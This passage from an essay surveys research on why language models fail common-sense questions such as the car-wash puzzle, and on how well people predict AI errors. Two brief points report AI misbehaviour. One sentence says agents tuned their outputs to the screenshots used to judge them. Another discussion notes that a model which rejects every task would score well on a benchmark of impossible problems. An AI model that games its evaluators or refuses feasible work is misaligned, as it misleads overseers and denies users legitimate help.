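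The improvement depends on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when the instruction to state the task first was used on its own, but in at most 30 percent of runs when the same instruction was part of a commercial product's long prompt.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested the same idea on 1,145 problems that can't be solved as stated. For example, the user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon or fill up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The questions include prices, times or distances that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided this trap in 54.8 percent of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30 percent. The more numbers a question contained, the more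 often the models fell into the trap. These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that made a strong model fail. They also reported no results for humans.

In some failures the model noticed the problem and carried out the request anyway. When Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked again about the underlying fact, without the original task, more than 90 percent of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but the wording of the task suppressed it.

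This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers asked again only where the model had already mentioned the problem, so we would expect it to know the fact. For Claude Opus 4.6, such cases made up about a quarter of its failures. In most of its other failures, the model never mentioned the problem, and nobody checked whether it knew about it. Jo's results suggest that a model can know the fact even when it doesn't mention the problem, but they cover only one question.

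Wu and colleagues also found that a short general instruction, such as to check first whether a task is feasible, made models avoid many more traps. But every problem in their test is impossible, so a model that rejected every task would also score well. Li and colleagues could detect such overcaution because half of their questions have no hidden condition. They tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations brought a reliable improvement, which was small. Another instruction, to imagine that the most important object was missing, raised the rate at which DeepSeek R1 acted on nonexistent conditions by 31 percentage points.

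A model can fail at a task because it lacks a fact or because it doesn't use a fact it knows. An exam that asks for the fact directly can show an employer that the model knows it, but not that the model will use it. Many models could correctly answer "Can you wash a car that isn't there?" but failed to apply that fact when planning a trip to the car wash.

### Four explanations

The lack of a body cannot by itself explain the car-wash failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite has no body and was right ten times out of ten, while more than a quarter of the human participants chose to walk. The lack of a body is a more plausible explanation for the poor ratings of movement and the weak physical and planning abilities in the 2026 profiles. Even there, models of similar size differ so much that something else must matter too.

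Training data plausibly explains many of these results. People often write that short distances are better walked, but almost never that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Shared data would also explain why models from different companies list similar properties, and why extra training on people's ratings of a few thousand words changes so much. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could state that the car has to be at the car wash, which it couldn't have done if its training data had simply lacked that fact.

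The wording of the question also contributes to models' mistakes. "Should I walk or drive?" implies that both are possible, and people don't usually mention a distance unless it matters. In a larger set of questions by Li and colleagues, models were right 70 percent of the time when the misleading detail was strong and 84 percent when it was weak. Still, such questions seldom misled the trained raters.

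Jo's experiment favours lack of attention to the goal as the explanation, since naming the task changed most answers. The other explanations may account for this lack of attention rather than compete with it. Training could have taught models to respond to distances before considering the purpose of a trip. A follower of Dreyfus would say that where a car is stands out only to someone who has had to get around with one. The failure does look like his problem of relevance, because the model has the fact but doesn't use it where it matters. But five models solved this problem reliably without bodies, so a body isn't necessary to solve it.

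### Tests that could separate them

Some of these explanations are easy to test. If the wording causes the errors, most of them should disappear when the question leaves out the distance or asks openly how to get the car washed. If the errors come from neglecting the goal, stating it first should help on Li and colleagues' paired questions without making models introduce conditions that don't apply. On those pairs, an instruction to break the goal into steps gave a reliable gain for only one of four models, which suggests that Jo's large effect may not extend far beyond the car wash question.

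Separating a lack of data from a lack of a body is harder. It would require training several versions of one model, all the same size and all on the same basic text. One version would also learn from video or a robot's camera and touch recordings, and another from written descriptions of the same scenes. If both improved equally at rating movements and noticing what has to be present, the original model had only lacked information. If the version with recordings did better, the descriptions would have left something out.

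Recordings are still data, so a model that watches them has no more of a body than one that reads. A test of whether acting matters would need one version of the model to control the robot and learn from the results of its own movements, and a matched version to receive only the recordings. If the version in control did better, that would be evidence that acting matters, but it would not show that hunger or pain matters, because an ordinary robot has neither. The existing comparison of Qwen models is a much weaker test, since it involves no movement and the versions may differ in more than their access to images.

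None of the car-wash studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Li and colleagues used model versions available in July. Because the question is famous, developers may have trained later models on it, which makes those models' success harder to interpret.

A different experiment did test that autumn's models. *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) describes a team that had general-purpose models steer a real car round a simple course in a car park without training them for it. *Modele językowe dostały do prowadzenia prawdziwy samochód* (Kowal, 2026) lists the models as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They steered using images from cameras mounted on the car. The experiment tests whether a model can turn what it has learned into movement. It doesn't test whether a model's plan would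 include bringing the car, because the model is already driving it.

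## How far people can predict a system unlike themselves

The argument that common sense depends on a shared body and shared experience concludes that people cannot predict a system that lacks these the way they predict one another. A more cautious version says that such a system is unpredictable only in limited ways. Neither version can be tested until someone specifies what they are trying to predict.

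### Four things to predict

A spectator at a game between a modern chess engine and an amateur could try to predict four things:

- The *outcome*. The engine will almost certainly win.
- The *particular action*, here the engine's next move. This is much harder, because anyone who could predict every move could play as well as the engine.
- *Which tasks will fail*. Engines have often misjudged fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a barrier that the stronger side cannot break through.
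- *What form a failure will take*. A human master who sees no way through will usually offer a draw, while an engine may report a winning advantage and shuffle its pieces back and forth.

When a chess engine plays an amateur, the engine's win is easier to predict than its moves because many different moves lead to a win. A spectator can predict the win without understanding chess, just by knowing that engines have beaten amateurs for decades.

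Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, separated outcomes from actions in a similar way. They gave 521 people and three AI models puzzles that both could solve reliably, but each puzzle had three to eight correct solutions. They then measured how evenly the correct answers were spread over the solutions:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

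Here pᵢ is the share of correct answers that give solution i, and k is the number of solutions. H is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all solutions are equally common. With four solutions, a model that chooses one of them 90 times out of 100 and a second one the other 10 times has an H of 0.23.

| | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
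| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| All five kinds of puzzle | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always filled in the same Sudoku square when it saw the same puzzle again. Someone could predict its choice from having watched it before, but not by imagining what they would do themselves. The models' choices also changed more than people's did when the researchers mirrored the board or highlighted some squares. But the human figures combine many people, while each model's figure comes from one system that answered a hundred times, and one person who solved the same puzzle a hundred times might be just as repetitive.

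### Projecting from oneself

People often predict one another by asking what they would do in the other's place. According to a 2007 theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, which *Position* (2024) applies to AI, people can readily use what they know about themselves to guess about unknown agents. This method works between people partly because they learn many things in a similar order. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add fractions, since schools teach fractions first.

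Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people use a problem's difficulty for humans to predict how well AI will do on it. They used 414 school mathematics problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of the problems and the average person 67 percent, but ChatGPT's results did not correlate with human difficulty. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results.

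Participants also treated ChatGPT's failures on easy problems as strong evidence of low ability, and its successes on hard ones as strong evidence of high ability. Both inferences are sensible if the agent has a single level of ability and finds the same problems hard as people do, but they are mistaken if its ranking of problems by difficulty differs from people's.

In a further experiment, participants assigned problems either to a person or to an AI. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. With ten problems of each kind, using people for the easy ones and the AI for the hard ones gives 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout. Making the AI seem less human helped participants use it well. After 60 rounds of practice, 34 percent still chose the AI for everything when it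 had a name and appeared to type its answers, but only 15 percent did so when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

Projection can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it and advice on baby food are equally useless, but no person would answer with advice on baby food. Among participants who saw errors that no person would make, 39 percent then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw equally useless but more understandable errors.

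These mathematics results concern an old model, but people also project onto AI outside mathematics. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Many people therefore seem to assume something like a general gap before comparing any test results.

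### Generalising from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how well it will answer others. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

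For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. An answer about a television comedy, for example, has little influence on what they expect in arithmetic. A program trained on the survey predicted fairly well which answers would change people's estimates (AUROC 0.81), so people generalise in consistent ways. The program also predicted that a wrong answer would change their estimates more often than a right one.

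Vafa and colleagues then used the program in place of people to check whether such expectations fit eight real models. When mistaken trust and mistaken distrust counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When mistaken trust counted so much more that relying on a model required 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 came last, because its good answers had raised expectations for questions that it then got wrong. However, the scores in that setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 pairs of questions, so the exact order of the models is not very informative.

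The study's theoretical point doesn't depend on that order. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well as the first on every kind of problem, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, while a user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic gets no wrong answers. So a model that does at least as well on every task can still give worse results when people choose the tasks by projection.

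### Human difficulty and model errors

If the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for models, people could at least use projection to predict which tasks models are likely to fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers rated each item from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought the average person was to fail it.

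The models generally did worse on items that people considered harder, but with few exceptions they made mistakes on even the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. Earlier models often avoided a question or gave a reply that was clearly not an answer, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, and were reasonably reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

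The *Nature* study predates most models that reason at length and excludes models that use tools. Researchers have since compared which problems are hard for people with which are hard for newer models. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. These rates explained 27 percent of the variation in how well models did on each problem when the models answered at once (a correlation of about 0.52), and 18 percent when they reasoned first (about 0.42). *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two other sets of mathematics problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested people and models on finding the best explanation for something, reports a correlation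 of 0.67.

A correlation of 0.5 between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model is useful for prediction but still leaves many mistakes. If both kinds of difficulty follow a normal distribution, a problem from the easier half for people has a two-in-three chance of being in the easier half for the model, compared with one in two by guessing. At a correlation of 0.67, the chance is 73 percent.

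The correlation also depends on how researchers measure human difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets, but its human measures included ones such as question length. In the Korean data, students' error rates predicted the models' results much better than the points examiners assigned to each problem.

Such results also differ depending on whether the tasks being compared are of one kind or several. Wang and colleagues measured the difficulty of puzzles by the time people took and the number of tokens models used while reasoning. Within each kind of puzzle, those that took people longer also tended to take models more tokens, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all the puzzles, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and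 the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. A person's sense of difficulty may therefore help to predict which mazes are harder for a model, but not whether mazes are harder for it than arithmetic.

Even two models with similar scores can fail on different problems. Park and colleagues therefore calculated the share of problems on which a model made more errors than the students did, and how much extended reasoning lowered this share on hard and on easy problems:

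DRG = (reduction on hard problems) − (reduction on easy problems)

Difficulty-aligned reasoning gain (DRG) is the drop in the share due to reasoning on hard problems minus the drop on easy ones. If reasoning lowers the share from 60 to 20 percent on hard problems and from 60 to 40 percent on easy ones, DRG is 40 − 20 = 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 reached similar accuracy, but their DRGs were 24.3 and −4.0 points. Someone who had learned where Sonnet 4 fails could therefore mispredict where Sonnet 4.5 fails.

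The results of the strongest models in the Korean study were easy to predict. Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4 percent of the problems when it reasoned at length, so anyone who always predicted success would have been right that often but would have missed every failure.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed long before language models that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that people find these skills easy because evolution has worked on them for a very long time, whereas abstract thought is recent. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the opposite belief, that what is easy or hard for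 people is also easy or hard for machines, as a fallacy that has influenced AI since its beginnings.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends part of Moravec's explanation. Evolution has made nearly everyone good at walking and seeing, and Erdil thinks people call such tasks easy because the best performers are not far ahead of the rest. By contrast, some mathematicians are many times as productive as others. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over mathematical reasoning and programming before the work of plumbers and surgeons. The forecast about mathematics has held up well so far, since AI has solved long-standing open problems.

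In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had tested the paradox. AI researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If 100 tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy and hard, difficulty for people would be unrelated to difficulty for machines. But if researchers discussed only the 50 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the correlation would appear to be −1.

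Narayanan also pointed out that image recognition was a standard example of the paradox until it improved dramatically around 2012. He was sceptical about AI reasoning in open-ended fields, including scientific research, and the mathematical results of 2026 count against part of that scepticism. But they fit his earlier suggestion that AI does best where it can get immediate and accurate feedback, since a proof can be checked more reliably than a legal argument.

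In the newer measurements, problems within a subject that are harder for people are usually somewhat harder for models too, so these results do not support the paradox as a general law. The reversal between arithmetic and mazes does fit the paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to make the idea testable by replacing "easy for humans" with measures such as how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, and how much of the skill people cannot put into words.

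### Reasons to expect limits

Even a system without a human body may be limited in how much it can surprise people, partly because it acts in the same physical world. A delivery robot with wheels and a laser scanner still has to go around a wall, and a person can predict that it will. But physics only limits which actions succeed, so a system may still attempt something that can't work. A language model can advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash, without facing the consequences itself.

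Language models also learn from human records, so their answers usually resemble something a person might write. This resemblance makes many conversations predictable, but it can mislead. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use models in place of human participants that human-like answers to one question don't imply human-like answers to related ones. A model may match people on a well-known experiment because the experiment was in its training data, but differ from them on a new version.

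Many tasks have fixed standards of success, and developers train systems to meet them, so people can expect a good programming agent to produce code that passes the given tests, whatever methods it uses. But a standard constrains only the results it measures. Mollick's agents, for example, tuned their worlds to the screenshots used to judge them.

Models also tend to share errors, so experience with one model helps somewhat in predicting another. In Wang and colleagues' study, the three models' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.76 to 0.88. This similarity is little help to someone who knows only people, and it may be weaker among stronger systems. In Wu and colleagues' tests with impossible tasks, the weaker models often failed on the same questions, while the failures of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped least with the others'.

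The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can interpret what someone says only if we assume that they mostly believe what we would consider true. Suppose a stranger says the same word whenever it rains. We take it to mean "rain" because we assume that the stranger notices the weather and usually tells the truth. If nothing a creature did made sense on such assumptions, we would have no reason to think it was speaking or had beliefs. On this view, any system that we can recognise as thinking must agree with us about a great deal.

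*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models can be interpreted in this way. The researchers inferred a model's belief from some of its answers and used that belief to predict other answers. This worked better for more capable models. But Davidson's argument allows any number of local surprises. A system can agree with people about millions of ordinary facts and still make a disastrous mistake in an invoice. One could also accept the argument and conclude that a very strange system doesn't think, but that wouldn't make its behaviour easier to predict.

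### Unfamiliar kinds of failure

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that how AI systems fail matters as well as how often. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for a web application in which users could practise three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but often set up illegal positions on it. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces movable but would have tried out the endgames. Mineault and colleagues call such errors "alien".

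Mineault and colleagues attribute the uneven abilities of AI systems to *cognitive dark matter*, meaning brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. One example is metacognition. Finished texts seldom show where the author stopped, doubted a step and checked it, so a model trained on them may not learn to do this. Mineault and colleagues propose also training models on recordings of eye movements, people's descriptions of their thinking, and brain activity. They expect these models to fail less often, and in ways that people can anticipate and correct.

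They also offer a statistical comparison, based on the time horizons that METR measures. If a system has the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, the longest task it completes with 80 percent reliability should be about a third as long as the longest it completes with 50 percent reliability:

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

The ratio has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and is 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means the risk of failure falls as the work goes on, which would happen if the worker noticed and repaired mistakes. It also means lower reliability on short tasks for workers with the same chance of completing a long one. A worker with an even chance of completing a ten-hour task is 80 percent reliable on tasks of up to two hours if the ratio is 0.2, but only on tasks of up to 24 minutes if it is 0.04. The human ratio may also partly reflect differences between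 people. If some workers are much better than others, the weak ones fail early and the average risk among those who remain falls, even if nobody repairs mistakes.

Mineault and colleagues say that people's intuitions about how AI will generalise are "dramatically off the mark", but they also acknowledge notable progress in building programs that predict when other AI systems will succeed. ADeLe, for example, makes forecasts from the demands of a task, and these were better than chance even on unfamiliar benchmarks. Both claims can be true because a system can be hard to predict by imagining oneself in its place but easier to predict from its past performance.

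The record is more useful for predicting which tasks a model will fail than how it will fail them. A profile might show that a model is weak at checking its own work, and a developer could conclude from this that the chess application was risky, but would not know to look for illegal positions. But once someone has seen that error, a few lines of code can check every position for it. "Alien" is also an impression from a few examples, since Mineault and colleagues did not ask people to predict the errors beforehand.

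### Reliability that users cannot see

Users who cannot tell where a system will fail have to decide whether to use it at all. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, analyses this decision with an economic model. It places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at certain random points and has to estimate the answers in between. If a task lies at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

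σ² = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a whole gap is one sixth of the gap's length. The user's benefit from relying on the AI is

U = 1 − σ² / q

where q is the error the user can tolerate before the AI becomes worse than doing without it. A doctor who chooses a drug dose has a low q, and someone who wants ideas for a party has a high one.

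Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If gaps of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average gap is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the way on the long ones, so they experience an average gap of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This is called the *inspection paradox*. Similarly, a benchmark that counts each gap equally would report an average error of 5/6, or 0.83, while a user with random tasks would experience 6.8/6, or 1.13. A user with a q of 1 would adopt the AI because of the benchmark and be worse off.

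If that user could tell which tasks fall in the short gaps, the AI would be worth using for those. Its average error on them is 0.33, which gives a benefit of 0.67 on a fifth of all tasks. A system can therefore be useful to someone who knows where it works, even when relying on it for everything would be a mistake.

With twice as many known points, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 metres. Users still spend 80 percent of their time in the long gaps, so the AI's errors are as uneven as before relative to their average. But the largest error is now 1, so the user with a q of 1 can rely on the AI for every task without loss. This user no longer benefits from knowing where the errors are largest, though a doctor with a q of 0.5 would still need to know.

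Users can learn from experience where a system is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways and reliability changes sharply between similar ones. Someone who gives up after a few bad answers stops learning about the system. Lessons from others may not help much either. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), participants learned descriptions of questions on which a model tended to succeed or fail. They expected it to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards, possibly because they applied a lesson about other questions to these.

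Gans's model is a simplified picture rather than a measurement, and it assumes that tasks close together for the AI are the ones its users consider similar. This assumption fails for Bhatia's 15-puzzle network, which solved hard boards but not the nearly finished ones that a person would group with them. A user may therefore draw the wrong lesson from even extensive experience with a system. An update can also change where the system fails.

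### Testing the system itself

Asking a model whether it will succeed is a poor substitute for testing it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. People with access to a model's internal activity may do better. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple statistical programs can use this activity to estimate whether a model will solve a mathematics or programming problem before it has produced a word. The difficulty they detect is specific to the model and differs systematically from human judgments of difficulty.

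Most users have to rely on tests of the system's output. Suppose an insurance company gives an AI system 200 past claims, chosen at random, and it handles 190 of them correctly. The company can expect it to be right on roughly 91 to 97 percent of similar claims. Employees can read the ten failures to learn what kinds of errors it makes. They don't need to imagine what it is like to be the system, or to know whether it has common sense.

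The test is valid only for the kinds of claims and the version of the system it covered. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model's success at predicting some facts about people often doesn't carry over to another fact about the same people. If the company starts insuring boats or the developer releases a new model, the employees have to test again. They would worry less about an experienced colleague who moved from cars to boats, because they know roughly what would confuse that person and when that person would ask for help.

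Even within the tested range, testing can miss rare failures. If the system invented no policy numbers in the 200 claims, the true rate of that error could still be as high as 1.5 percent. At 10,000 claims a month, that would be 150 invented policy numbers.
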